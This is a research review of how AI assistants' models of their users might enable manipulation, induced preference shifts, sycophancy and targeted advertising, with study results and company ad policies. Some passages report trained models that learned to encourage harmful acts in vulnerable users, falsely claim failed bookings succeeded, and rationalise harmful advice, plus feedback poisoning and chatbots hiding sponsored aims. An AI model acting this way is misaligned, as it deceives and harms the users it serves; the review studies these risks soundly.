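A user model that helps an assistant choose a restaurant could also help a company sell the user something. Suppose the woman with the faulty bicycle has told an assistant that a steep hill on her way to work exhausts her, and that she has felt lonely since her friends stopped inviting her on rides. The company behind the assistant earns a commission on a €1,500 electric bicycle. The assistant could tell her that a motor would make the hill much easier, which is true and relevant to whether the bicycle is worth the money. It could also use her loneliness to sell the bicycle, by telling her that her friends will forget her if she can't keep up with them.

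The remark about her friends is manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing or weakening their ability to weigh the relevant reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and offers evidence that people can examine for themselves. They consider the process of manipulation harmful whatever its outcome, so on their view the remark would have wronged her even if she had bought the bicycle and loved it.

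Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make people believe, want or feel something the manipulator thinks they shouldn't. That fits the remark about her friends, if the assistant has no reason to believe it. It fits less well with constant nagging, which needn't trick anyone but which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists as an example. The entry also lists making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's advice, which an assistant is well placed to do.

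Most experiments on AI and persuasion only measure whether people change their minds, which both good reasons and manipulation can achieve. Some good reasons also depend on a person's circumstances, so an assistant has to know about those circumstances to offer them. If personal data makes AI more persuasive, that doesn't necessarily mean AI has become more manipulative.

### How a user model could help a persuader

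The assistant could use a good user model to choose its argument, timing and tone, and which bicycle to show first. It might mention the hill just after she has climbed it in the rain, quote test results if she likes numbers, and list the €1,500 bicycle above a cheaper one that would suit her equally well.

Choosing an argument for each person helps only if different arguments work on different people. Suppose half of potential buyers care mostly about money and half mostly about fitness. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each argument raises their interest on a 100-point scale.

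| Argument | Buyers who care about money | Buyers who care about fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Saves on train fares | 12 | 6 |
| Gets you cycling more | 4 | 10 |

Telling everyone about train fares raises interest by 9 points on average. Giving all buyers the argument that suits them raises it by 11, so even perfect knowledge adds only 2 points. If the user model sometimes puts buyers in the wrong group, then

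average rise = 5 + 6 × share of buyers in the right group

With 80% in the right group, the average is 9.8 points. With 60%, it is 8.6, which is worse than ignoring the user model and telling everyone about train fares. Similarly, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person were less persuasive than generic ones.

### Advertisements matched to personality

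Early experiments suggested that tailoring a message to its reader could make it much more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people with opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. The 120 participants compared the two advertisements in each pair and filled in a personality questionnaire. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the advertisement written for extraverts by an extra 0.40 standard deviations. The effect was 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, with no detectable effect for agreeableness. In a repeat of the test with 471 people, the three effects shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the advertisements made no detectable difference.

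However, the participants compared an advertisement written for people like them with one written for their opposites. In the invented example, that is like comparing the 11 points from matched arguments with the 5 points from mismatched ones. This 6-point gap is three times the 2 points a seller would gain by switching from the best generic argument to matched ones.

The results also depended on what was measured. Matz and colleagues showed 192 people several iPhone advertisements and asked how much they would pay for the phone in each, though nobody had to buy one. For each extra standard deviation of extraversion, people said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. In a later experiment, which also didn't require a purchase, 320 people saw only one advertisement each. They still rated an advertisement that matched their personality as more effective,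 by 0.25 standard deviations, but the effect on what they would pay was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

Other research has also found that a chatbot can change people's impressions without consistently changing what they do, so an advertisement that seems more persuasive may not sell more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust and empathy, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave to charity.

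### Debates and political conversations

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

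The researchers compared the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent. Against GPT-4 with the six facts, the odds were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%. Against GPT-4 without the facts, they were 22% higher, which could easily be chance. The odds were about 48% higher with the facts than without them (1.81/1.22 = 1.48). If the facts made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence that they helped. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

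A far larger study found a much smaller benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

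The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. They trained others on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about each person, such as age and political party. For the rest, a separate model used all this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64, allowing for the margin of error), and no method added more than 1 point.

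| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Reply length may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the debates, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at a time, so it had to choose which arguments to make. In the political conversations, a recent version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide information. A chatbot that can make that many claims can mention both train fares and fitness, so it doesn't need to know which one the buyer cares about.

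A later experiment supports this explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against champion debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply, compared with the AI's 294, and the AI won by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had since coached.

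The chatbots without personal data could still read what people wrote and respond to their objections. The 0.43 points are therefore the benefit of knowing something about people in advance, beyond anything they revealed during the conversation.

It is less clear how much the kind of data matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that effective tailoring requires richer information, such as personality traits or moral values. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from demographic tailoring in their own experiment, but agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that this result may be a lower limit on the benefit of tailoring. But GPT-4 apparently gained more from six demographic facts than the models in the larger study gained from people's explanations of their own views. If richer data made the main difference, one would expect the opposite. Chance may partly explain this, because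 the margin of error in the debates was wide.

The large study also makes it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, even though presenting facts and evidence sounds like rational persuasion. Someone who changes their mind because of 25 claims, several of them false, has not had a fair chance to weigh the reasons.

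### Assistants with a memory

Months of conversations can reveal more about someone than a few facts about their age and politics. The study that comes closest to testing real memory is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed personal relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no memory of previous days, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile from a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality.

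People in both personalised groups noticed that the model had more information about them, but they didn't feel closer to it than the other participants did. At the end, everyone listed unusual uses for a household object and could accept suggestions from the AI. The personalised groups were no more willing than the others to accept impossible suggestions.

After the first session, participants were less inclined to take the model's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. The model's memory was still empty at that point, so the instruction to personalise its answers had probably put people off. Much of the difference disappeared in the questionnaire group over the following days.

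Two results suggest that memory could still help a persuader. People whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster from day to day. The researchers looked at many outcomes and didn't correct these two for the number of comparisons, so both may be due to chance. If the second is real, the information an assistant has stored about a user would help it collect more.

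This model was giving advice, not trying to sell anything. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests persuasion directly and reports that models were significantly more persuasive when they had a client's full profile. But another language model scored those conversations, and it may rate an argument that mentions the client's job and children as more persuasive than the client would find it.

### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

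Advertisers have the most obvious motive to use what an assistant infers about its users. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred a profile of each user from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and worked it into the answers. They told 179 people that the study was about a chatbot's personality and asked them to use it for tasks such as planning meals. About a third saw no advertisements, a third saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw ones with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer.

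Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands, but many didn't realise they were advertisements. One person noticed Coursera and LinkedIn, and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people who received the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and very few clicked on it. But some of the advertising was obvious. For example, one participant's cover letter for a teaching job included a sentence about designing classroom materials with Canva.

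People who received GPT-4o answers with unlabelled advertisements rated the answers as more credible, helpful and convincing than people who received answers without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled. Once people learned what the chatbot was doing, many called it manipulative or intrusive.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, write that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products. The evidence is thin because the study didn't measure purchases. It found that 27 people asked about an advertised product and 21 said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions. But the 21 included people who had seen no advertisements, and the suggestions included tips for baking bread. The study also had no group with untargeted advertisements, so it can't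 show whether the profiles made any difference.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column of the table shows how well people could identify the sponsored books afterwards, measured as the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias was counted as zero.

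| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Showing the sponsored books first had little effect, since people choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time. What the chatbot wrote about the books had a much larger effect. It often linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it did this more. But sponsored choices were more strongly associated with how much the chatbot made the other books less appealing, through either caveats or flat descriptions. The models chose which tactics to use,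 so the study can't show how many sales each one caused. A chatbot could also add caveats to every rival book without knowing anything about the reader.

When the researchers offered people a dollar in place of their book, 30% to 39% of each group preferred to keep the book. The differences between groups could be due to chance, which the researchers take as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But most people preferred the dollar, so their choices are weak evidence of how well the books suited them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of each of the three persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar.

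A real advertiser could do more with a user model than these chatbots did. It could promote only the books a reader was likely to enjoy, which would probably sell more of them and harm the reader less. According to Tang and Shin, OpenAI has said it won't let advertisements alter ChatGPT's answers, so both experiments test a practice the company has ruled out for now.

### From a better user model to greater influence

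These experiments show that AI can be very persuasive and that personal data sometimes makes it slightly more so. Even a small benefit may matter to a company with millions of customers, just as video platforms welcome a 0.05% rise in daily users. But a better user model increases influence only if it contains information relevant to the decision. The digital twins that predicted people's purchases did worse with a full survey transcript than with a few relevant answers.

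Most of the experiments also told the persuader about people's traits or demographics, which are different from their preferences. If the assistant knows that the woman wants an easier ride to work, it can recommend a bicycle that provides one. It might sell more bicycles this way without being any better at changing anyone's mind.

Researchers know very little about repeated influence. *MERIT* (2026) notes that work on persuasive dialogue has mostly covered single sessions. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians, but didn't compare chatbots with and without personal data. The effect of a single conversation fades but doesn't vanish. In the British study of 707 issues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with champion debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median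 of ten months.

Suppose personal data adds 0.43 points to the effect of every weekly conversation, and that 80% of the addition survives from each week to the next, which leaves 41% after four weeks. The total would then grow towards

0.43 + 0.43 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.8² + … = 0.43 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.15 points

That is slightly less than the models gained in a single conversation from being told to provide facts. But the ten-month result suggests that part of the effect fades much more slowly than the calculation assumes, which would make the total larger. The calculation also assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. Users might come to trust an assistant that has been right about other things, or they might tire of repeated arguments about electric bicycles.

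An average can also hide a few people who are very easy to influence. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by about that much, or that 2% of people moved by 21.5 points and nobody else moved. A persuader with a good user model could look for that 2%. ChatGPT's memories have included one user's loneliness and another's fear of failure. The remark about the woman's friends exploits this kind of weakness.

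None of these experiments gave the persuader information about a person's weaknesses inferred from their real conversations, or tested whether it helps to wait until the person is having a bad day. The closest evidence is about manipulative tactics in general. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which AI agents with hidden aims swayed decisions just as well without established psychological tactics as with them. In their study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make a model more successful. Neither result rules out that a tactic would work much better when aimed at a particular person's fear.

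Researchers could test whether knowing a person's preferences makes an assistant more persuasive by giving it a harmless goal, such as promoting one of two equally good charities, since it would be unethical to have it exploit lonely people's fears to sell them things. They would follow volunteers for several months. Some volunteers' assistants would use their real chat history, some a stranger's, and some none. If the assistants with the real history were the most persuasive, the researchers could then check whether they had used it to find better reasons or to find emotional vulnerabilities.

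## Can acting on inferred preferences change them?

A system can change what people want without trying to persuade them. Suppose a video app infers that the woman with the faulty bicycle has a mild interest in cycling and shows her more cycling videos. She watches some of them because they are there. The app treats these views, which it helped to cause, as further evidence that she likes cycling, and shows her still more.

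### How a mild interest grows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app shows her 100 videos a week and that she has a 10% chance of watching any cycling video it offers. The app estimates this chance correctly and gives cycling the same share of her feed, so she gets 10 cycling videos in the first week. Suppose also that she grows fonder of what she often sees, so that every ten cycling videos in her feed raise the chance by two percentage points. The chance then grows by a fifth each week:

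chance in week n = 10% × 1.2ⁿ⁻¹

| Week | Cycling videos in her feed | Chance she watches each one | Cycling videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 21 | 21% | 4 |
| 9 | 43 | 43% | 18 |

If the app had kept showing her 10 cycling videos a week, the chance would have reached only 26% by week 9. So the feedback loop accounts for 17 of the 33 percentage points it rose, and steady exposure for the other 16.

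Another user could leave exactly the same log without any change in taste. She has loved cycling films for years but assumed the app had only bad ones. She tries one, then a few more, and watches a larger share each week as she finds out how good they are. The app helped her discover videos she already had a taste for, whereas it gave the first woman a new one.

An experiment would answer part of the question. If the app held a random group of users at 10 cycling videos a week, comparing them with other users would show how much the extra videos increased viewing. But extra videos increase viewing for both women, so the experiment wouldn't separate discovery from influence either. Knowing what each woman liked before she used the app would help. An assistant might have a conversation from last year in which the second woman described her favourite race films.

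### What exposure does to real people

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one in future.

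Before the conversations, about 68% of the people who got the AI had wanted it, as had about 62% of those who got a stranger. Talking to the AI raised the share who wanted the AI by only about 2 points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by about 17. These changes are rough because the wording of the question changed slightly in between. People also found strangers much less judgmental than they had expected, and the AI more supportive. At least some of them had learned something about their options, which isn't the same as acquiring a new taste.

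Shi and colleagues also report on a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how preferences would have changed without it.

Other changes are short-lived. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a study of 200 American adults. Those who thought through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini put more weight on personal concerns than a comparison group did, but the difference had faded by the next task. The shift would still matter if someone bought something before it faded.

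Some preferences hardly change. Nearly all the returning PRISM participants stood by their earlier statements about how an AI should behave, even though Kirk and colleagues found that the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% in the meantime. Reluctance to disown their own words may explain some of this, but broad wishes of this kind seem likely to be more stable than a choice of whom to talk to.

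### Making people easier to satisfy

When a system that is trying to serve a person changes that person's preferences, researchers call the change an induced preference shift. A system may have an incentive to cause such shifts, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users whose tastes could lie anywhere on a circle. Users chose more predictably at some points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes there.

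The researchers scored each recommender's selections against three sets of preferences: those users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random.

| Preferences used for scoring | Recommender that looks one step ahead | Recommender that plans further ahead | Same, with a penalty for shifting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
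| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement (the top row) would pick the second recommender, even though its selections had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The penalty made that value positive but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, so it shows how a recommender could go wrong but not how often real ones do.

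Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in a more general form. Many systems aim to maximise something like

total satisfaction = R(θ₁, action 1) + R(θ₂, action 2) + R(θ₃, action 3) + …

Here θ is the user's state of mind at each step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R is the value that a user in that state gives to the action. The system can raise the total by choosing better actions. Because each action can affect the next θ, it can also do so by turning the user into someone who values its actions more highly.

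In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more. He values the first one at −100 and each later one at 100, so the total after n steps is −100 + 100 × (n − 1). If leaving Bob alone is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories scores the same after two steps and higher after three.

One might therefore let a different Bob do the judging, but that has its own problems.

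| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob at the end | Converts him at once |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Does nothing |

The first row resembles recommenders that maximise long-term engagement. The second resembles the usual training of language models, in which people judge a response after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and conclude that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. A system that planned only one step ahead would spare Bob, but it might choose clickbait, which gets a click and later loses the user's trust.

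The problem is also easy to overlook. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most methods for training and evaluating language models don't allow for preferences that change.

### Changed compared with what?

To say that a system changed someone's preferences, we need to know how those preferences would have developed without it. For Carroll and colleagues (2022), the ideal comparison is a user who could look through everything available and choose freely. Nobody can look through billions of videos, so they used random selection as an approximation.

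But random selection isn't neutral. If half of a library is football videos, a random feed is half football, and may turn some people into football fans. Real users would also soon leave an app that showed random videos, so it would be hard to observe how their tastes developed. A feed of the newest posts from accounts people follow, like the one in the Twitter study, is more realistic, but the platform has already influenced whom they follow.

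The choice is even harder for an AI assistant, because not answering doesn't protect a person's preferences from influence. Someone who asks which boots to buy and gets no answer will ask a friend or a shop assistant instead, or find a website that earns a commission.

Comparing what happened with a forecast of what would have happened without the system is useful for measuring the system's influence. But even a perfect forecast wouldn't show what ought to happen, so whether the influence was good is a separate question. For example, a person might have drifted into gambling on their own, and a system that had to leave this drift alone wouldn't help them. Carroll and colleagues count this as a weakness of their own approach.

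### Training on users' approval

An assistant can also exploit preferences that it doesn't change. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful answers. In one setting, users tempted by drugs or violence liked being encouraged, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, the ticket-booking software failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

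The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. Background information in the conversations suggested, for example, that a user was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the rest appropriate advice. This is a sort of personalisation, since the model learned which users would reward which answers.

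Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety training data did little, even at up to 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model being trained switched from lying to talking people out of their trips. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often did not change.

Most of these simulated users knew what they wanted from the start, so the model was learning to please them. The setting closest to induced preference shift involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made these users much more likely to go ahead. The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are far weaker than today's, and no real people took part.

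*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and cites a 2025 OpenAI disclosure about sycophancy as a risk of this practice. The study itself found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model repeat false claims to all its users, not just those who gave the feedback.

### Flattery from an assistant that remembers

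*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about a user makes assistants more sycophantic. Over two weeks, 38 American students each put roughly 90 of their everyday questions to a chatbot. The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the storyteller had done anything wrong.

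The table shows how often this happened without any information about the user, and how many percentage points the rate rose with the student's chats or a memory profile distilled from them.

| Model | No context | With the user's chats | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
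| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The detailed results don't support the conclusion that the models flattered people because they knew them better. Long conversations that had nothing to do with the user also added 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and that instruction may have mattered more than the profiles' content. For the two models the researchers checked, how well the model understood the student's personality made no detectable difference. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that an assistant can use someone's history without becoming more sycophantic, at least on this test.

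Understanding the user did matter for politics. The students rated how closely the models' explanations of public policy matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the models access to the students' chats made no difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it had inferred nothing.

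This could start a feedback loop. An assistant that infers a mild political leaning might frame the news to suit it, then treat the user's approval as evidence of a stronger leaning. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's views changed.

### When an agent does the choosing

The loop is more direct when an assistant chooses on the user's behalf, like the earlier assistant that books aisle seats and then finds them in the user's email. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) examined how people's choices change when they delegate them. For each of 1,000 people, GPT-4o first chose repeatedly between two Facebook pages the person already followed. Compared with random picks from each pair, the model favoured popular pages by 0.21 standard deviations when it had no information about the person and by 0.08 when it had a profile. But with the profile, its choices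 also covered a narrower range of topics.

In a second study, 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents picked from the same lists. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations.

| | Generic agent | Agent with a profile from the person's ChatGPT history |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Range of topics | +0.29 | no clear difference |
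| How much the items differed from one another | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent made people's choices much less distinctive, while the personalised one made them more distinctive than when people chose for themselves. But personalisation also reduced the variety within each person's choices. Agents' choices were also less distinctive and less varied when they picked one item at a time, or when they worked from the person's earlier choices of the same kind of item. An agent that buys someone a book each month would probably pick one book at a time and base its choice on the person's earlier books.

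The agents made these choices, and nobody had to live with them. People's preferences would change if they grew to like what an agent picked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. It is unclear whether this also happens when software makes the choice. Leaving the choice to the person may offer some protection. When Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT arrange the lists but let people choose from them, the arrangement barely affected how unusual or varied their choices were.

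### Which changes are legitimate?

Teachers, doctors and friends often change what people want. Schools try to make children value fairness, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that the task is to govern it. Changing what users want may be the purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot.

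This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all preference change. Suppose the system gets Bob to exercise instead of showing him conspiracy theories. He hates the first session and loves the later ones, so the numbers are the same as before, but few people would object. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a change that seems desirable. But the reply doesn't justify any particular change. To judge one, we need to know more than how satisfied the person was at each step.

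Three possible tests are whether the person consented beforehand, whether they endorse the change on reflection, and whether the influence would still work if they knew its aim. These tests give different results. In the third case below, also from Carroll and colleagues, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one.

| Case | Consents beforehand | Endorses it afterwards | Works with an open aim |
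|---|---|---|---|
| Bob asks for help to enjoy exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An app turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| An assistant helps Derek become a poet | Yes | No | Yes |
| A school teaches a child to value fairness | Too young | Usually | Yes |

**Consent** protects Bob from the app, but people can't always foresee what a change will be like, as Derek's case shows. They may also withdraw consent. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. The assistant has to go against one of her two requests. And people who switch on personalisation have agreed to let the system adapt to their tastes, but they haven't necessarily agreed to let it change those tastes.

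**Endorsement on reflection** would detect Derek's misery. Kanwal and Tran propose allowing a system to influence someone only if the person's dissatisfaction with the whole process, judged by their final preferences, stays below a limit. But Bob the conspiracy theorist would pass this test, because the system has changed the preferences he judges by. Kanwal and Tran add other conditions, such as a limit on conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, but Bob might have no such conflict if he is thoroughly converted. It would be better to ask him after some time away from the app, once he has heard the strongest case against his new beliefs.

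**Openness about the aim** rules out influence that depends on concealment. A coach can tell Bob that the sessions are meant to make him enjoy exercise, and they will work just as well. A company would find it harder to tell him that its app was making him easier to entertain. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases in which a system gradually turns its own objectives into the user's wishes. But openness doesn't guarantee that influence is fair, since many people in the e-book experiment chose sponsored books despite a warning and labels.

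Asking the assistant about its aim isn't enough either. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models reason before answering, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The company would therefore have to disclose what it trained the model to achieve.

Consent and openness seem to matter most when a company profits from changing a user's preferences, because the company then has a motive to produce the user's later satisfaction. In the cycling example, the app could tell the woman in week 9 that cycling has gone from 10 of her weekly videos to 43, and that the app earns more from advertisements when she watches cycling videos. It could then offer to go back to 10. If she declined, that would be better evidence of what she wants than the 18 videos she watched.

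## Which company policies, laws and user controls limit this modelling?

Users can't count on apps to offer to undo their own influence, because doing so would mean giving up advertising money. The existing limits come mostly from privacy policies, which companies can rewrite, and from laws, most of which predate assistants with memories.

### Which chats choose the advertisement?

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, to adults on its free plan and the low-cost Go plan. At the end of August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that ChatGPT picked advertisements using the current conversation, the user's rough location and device type, and would not use earlier chats or memories unless the user opted in.

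This is right for most of Europe but wrong for the United States. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that the American test matched advertisements to people's past chats from the start. Pogorelec's article doesn't mention Europe, but it appeared just after the European launch, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) had announced for 31 countries. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that personalised advertisements are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* also treats the promised opt-in as a stage in the European launch. Elsewhere, users can turn personalisation off, and ChatGPT then bases advertisements on the current chat.

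OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the United Kingdom, describes both kinds of advertisement.

| | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may use | Current chat, location, time of day, type of device | Also past chats, reactions to earlier advertisements, and information from advertisers |
| Legal ground | OpenAI's "legitimate interests" | The user's consent |

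OpenAI says that advertisers never see anyone's chats or memories and can't influence ChatGPT's answers. They receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. But advertisers also send information to OpenAI, which says it could learn about people's purchases this way. It now offers advertisers a "pixel", a piece of code for their own websites that helps measure what an advertisement led to. If the woman with the faulty bicycle buys a new one, the shop may be able to tell OpenAI, even if she never mentions it to ChatGPT.

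OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. This rule governs where advertisements appear, but the help page does not say whether a conversation about an illness can influence which advertisement appears below a later answer about hotels.

Another safeguard depends on inferring users' attributes. OpenAI estimates users' ages to avoid showing advertisements to children, using evidence such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. An assistant that inferred less about its users would be worse at identifying children.

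ChatGPT can show users why they received an advertisement and which topics it has linked to them, and users can delete that data. They can't tell whether the list of topics is complete. Outside researchers could test this by giving two accounts different histories, asking both the same question and comparing the advertisements.

Separately, OpenAI may train its models on people's chats unless they opt out. It removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it keeps them for legal or security reasons or has already separated them from the account for use in training.

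### Chats and feeds at Meta

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to help select the posts, videos and advertisements they see on its other services. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) reported that users couldn't opt out, and that the change didn't yet apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

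In 2026, Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* that data other businesses share with it would help shape people's feeds and Meta AI's responses, as well as advertisements. Meta presented this as a new use of data it already had. But it also removed a control that had let users disconnect this activity from their accounts, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses*. The remaining setting lets users manage how Meta uses the data.

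Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show people advertisements. When it describes this exception, Meta doesn't mention the posts and videos in people's feeds. The exception also depends on the topic of a conversation, so it may not cover conversations about food, which can make an illness obvious.

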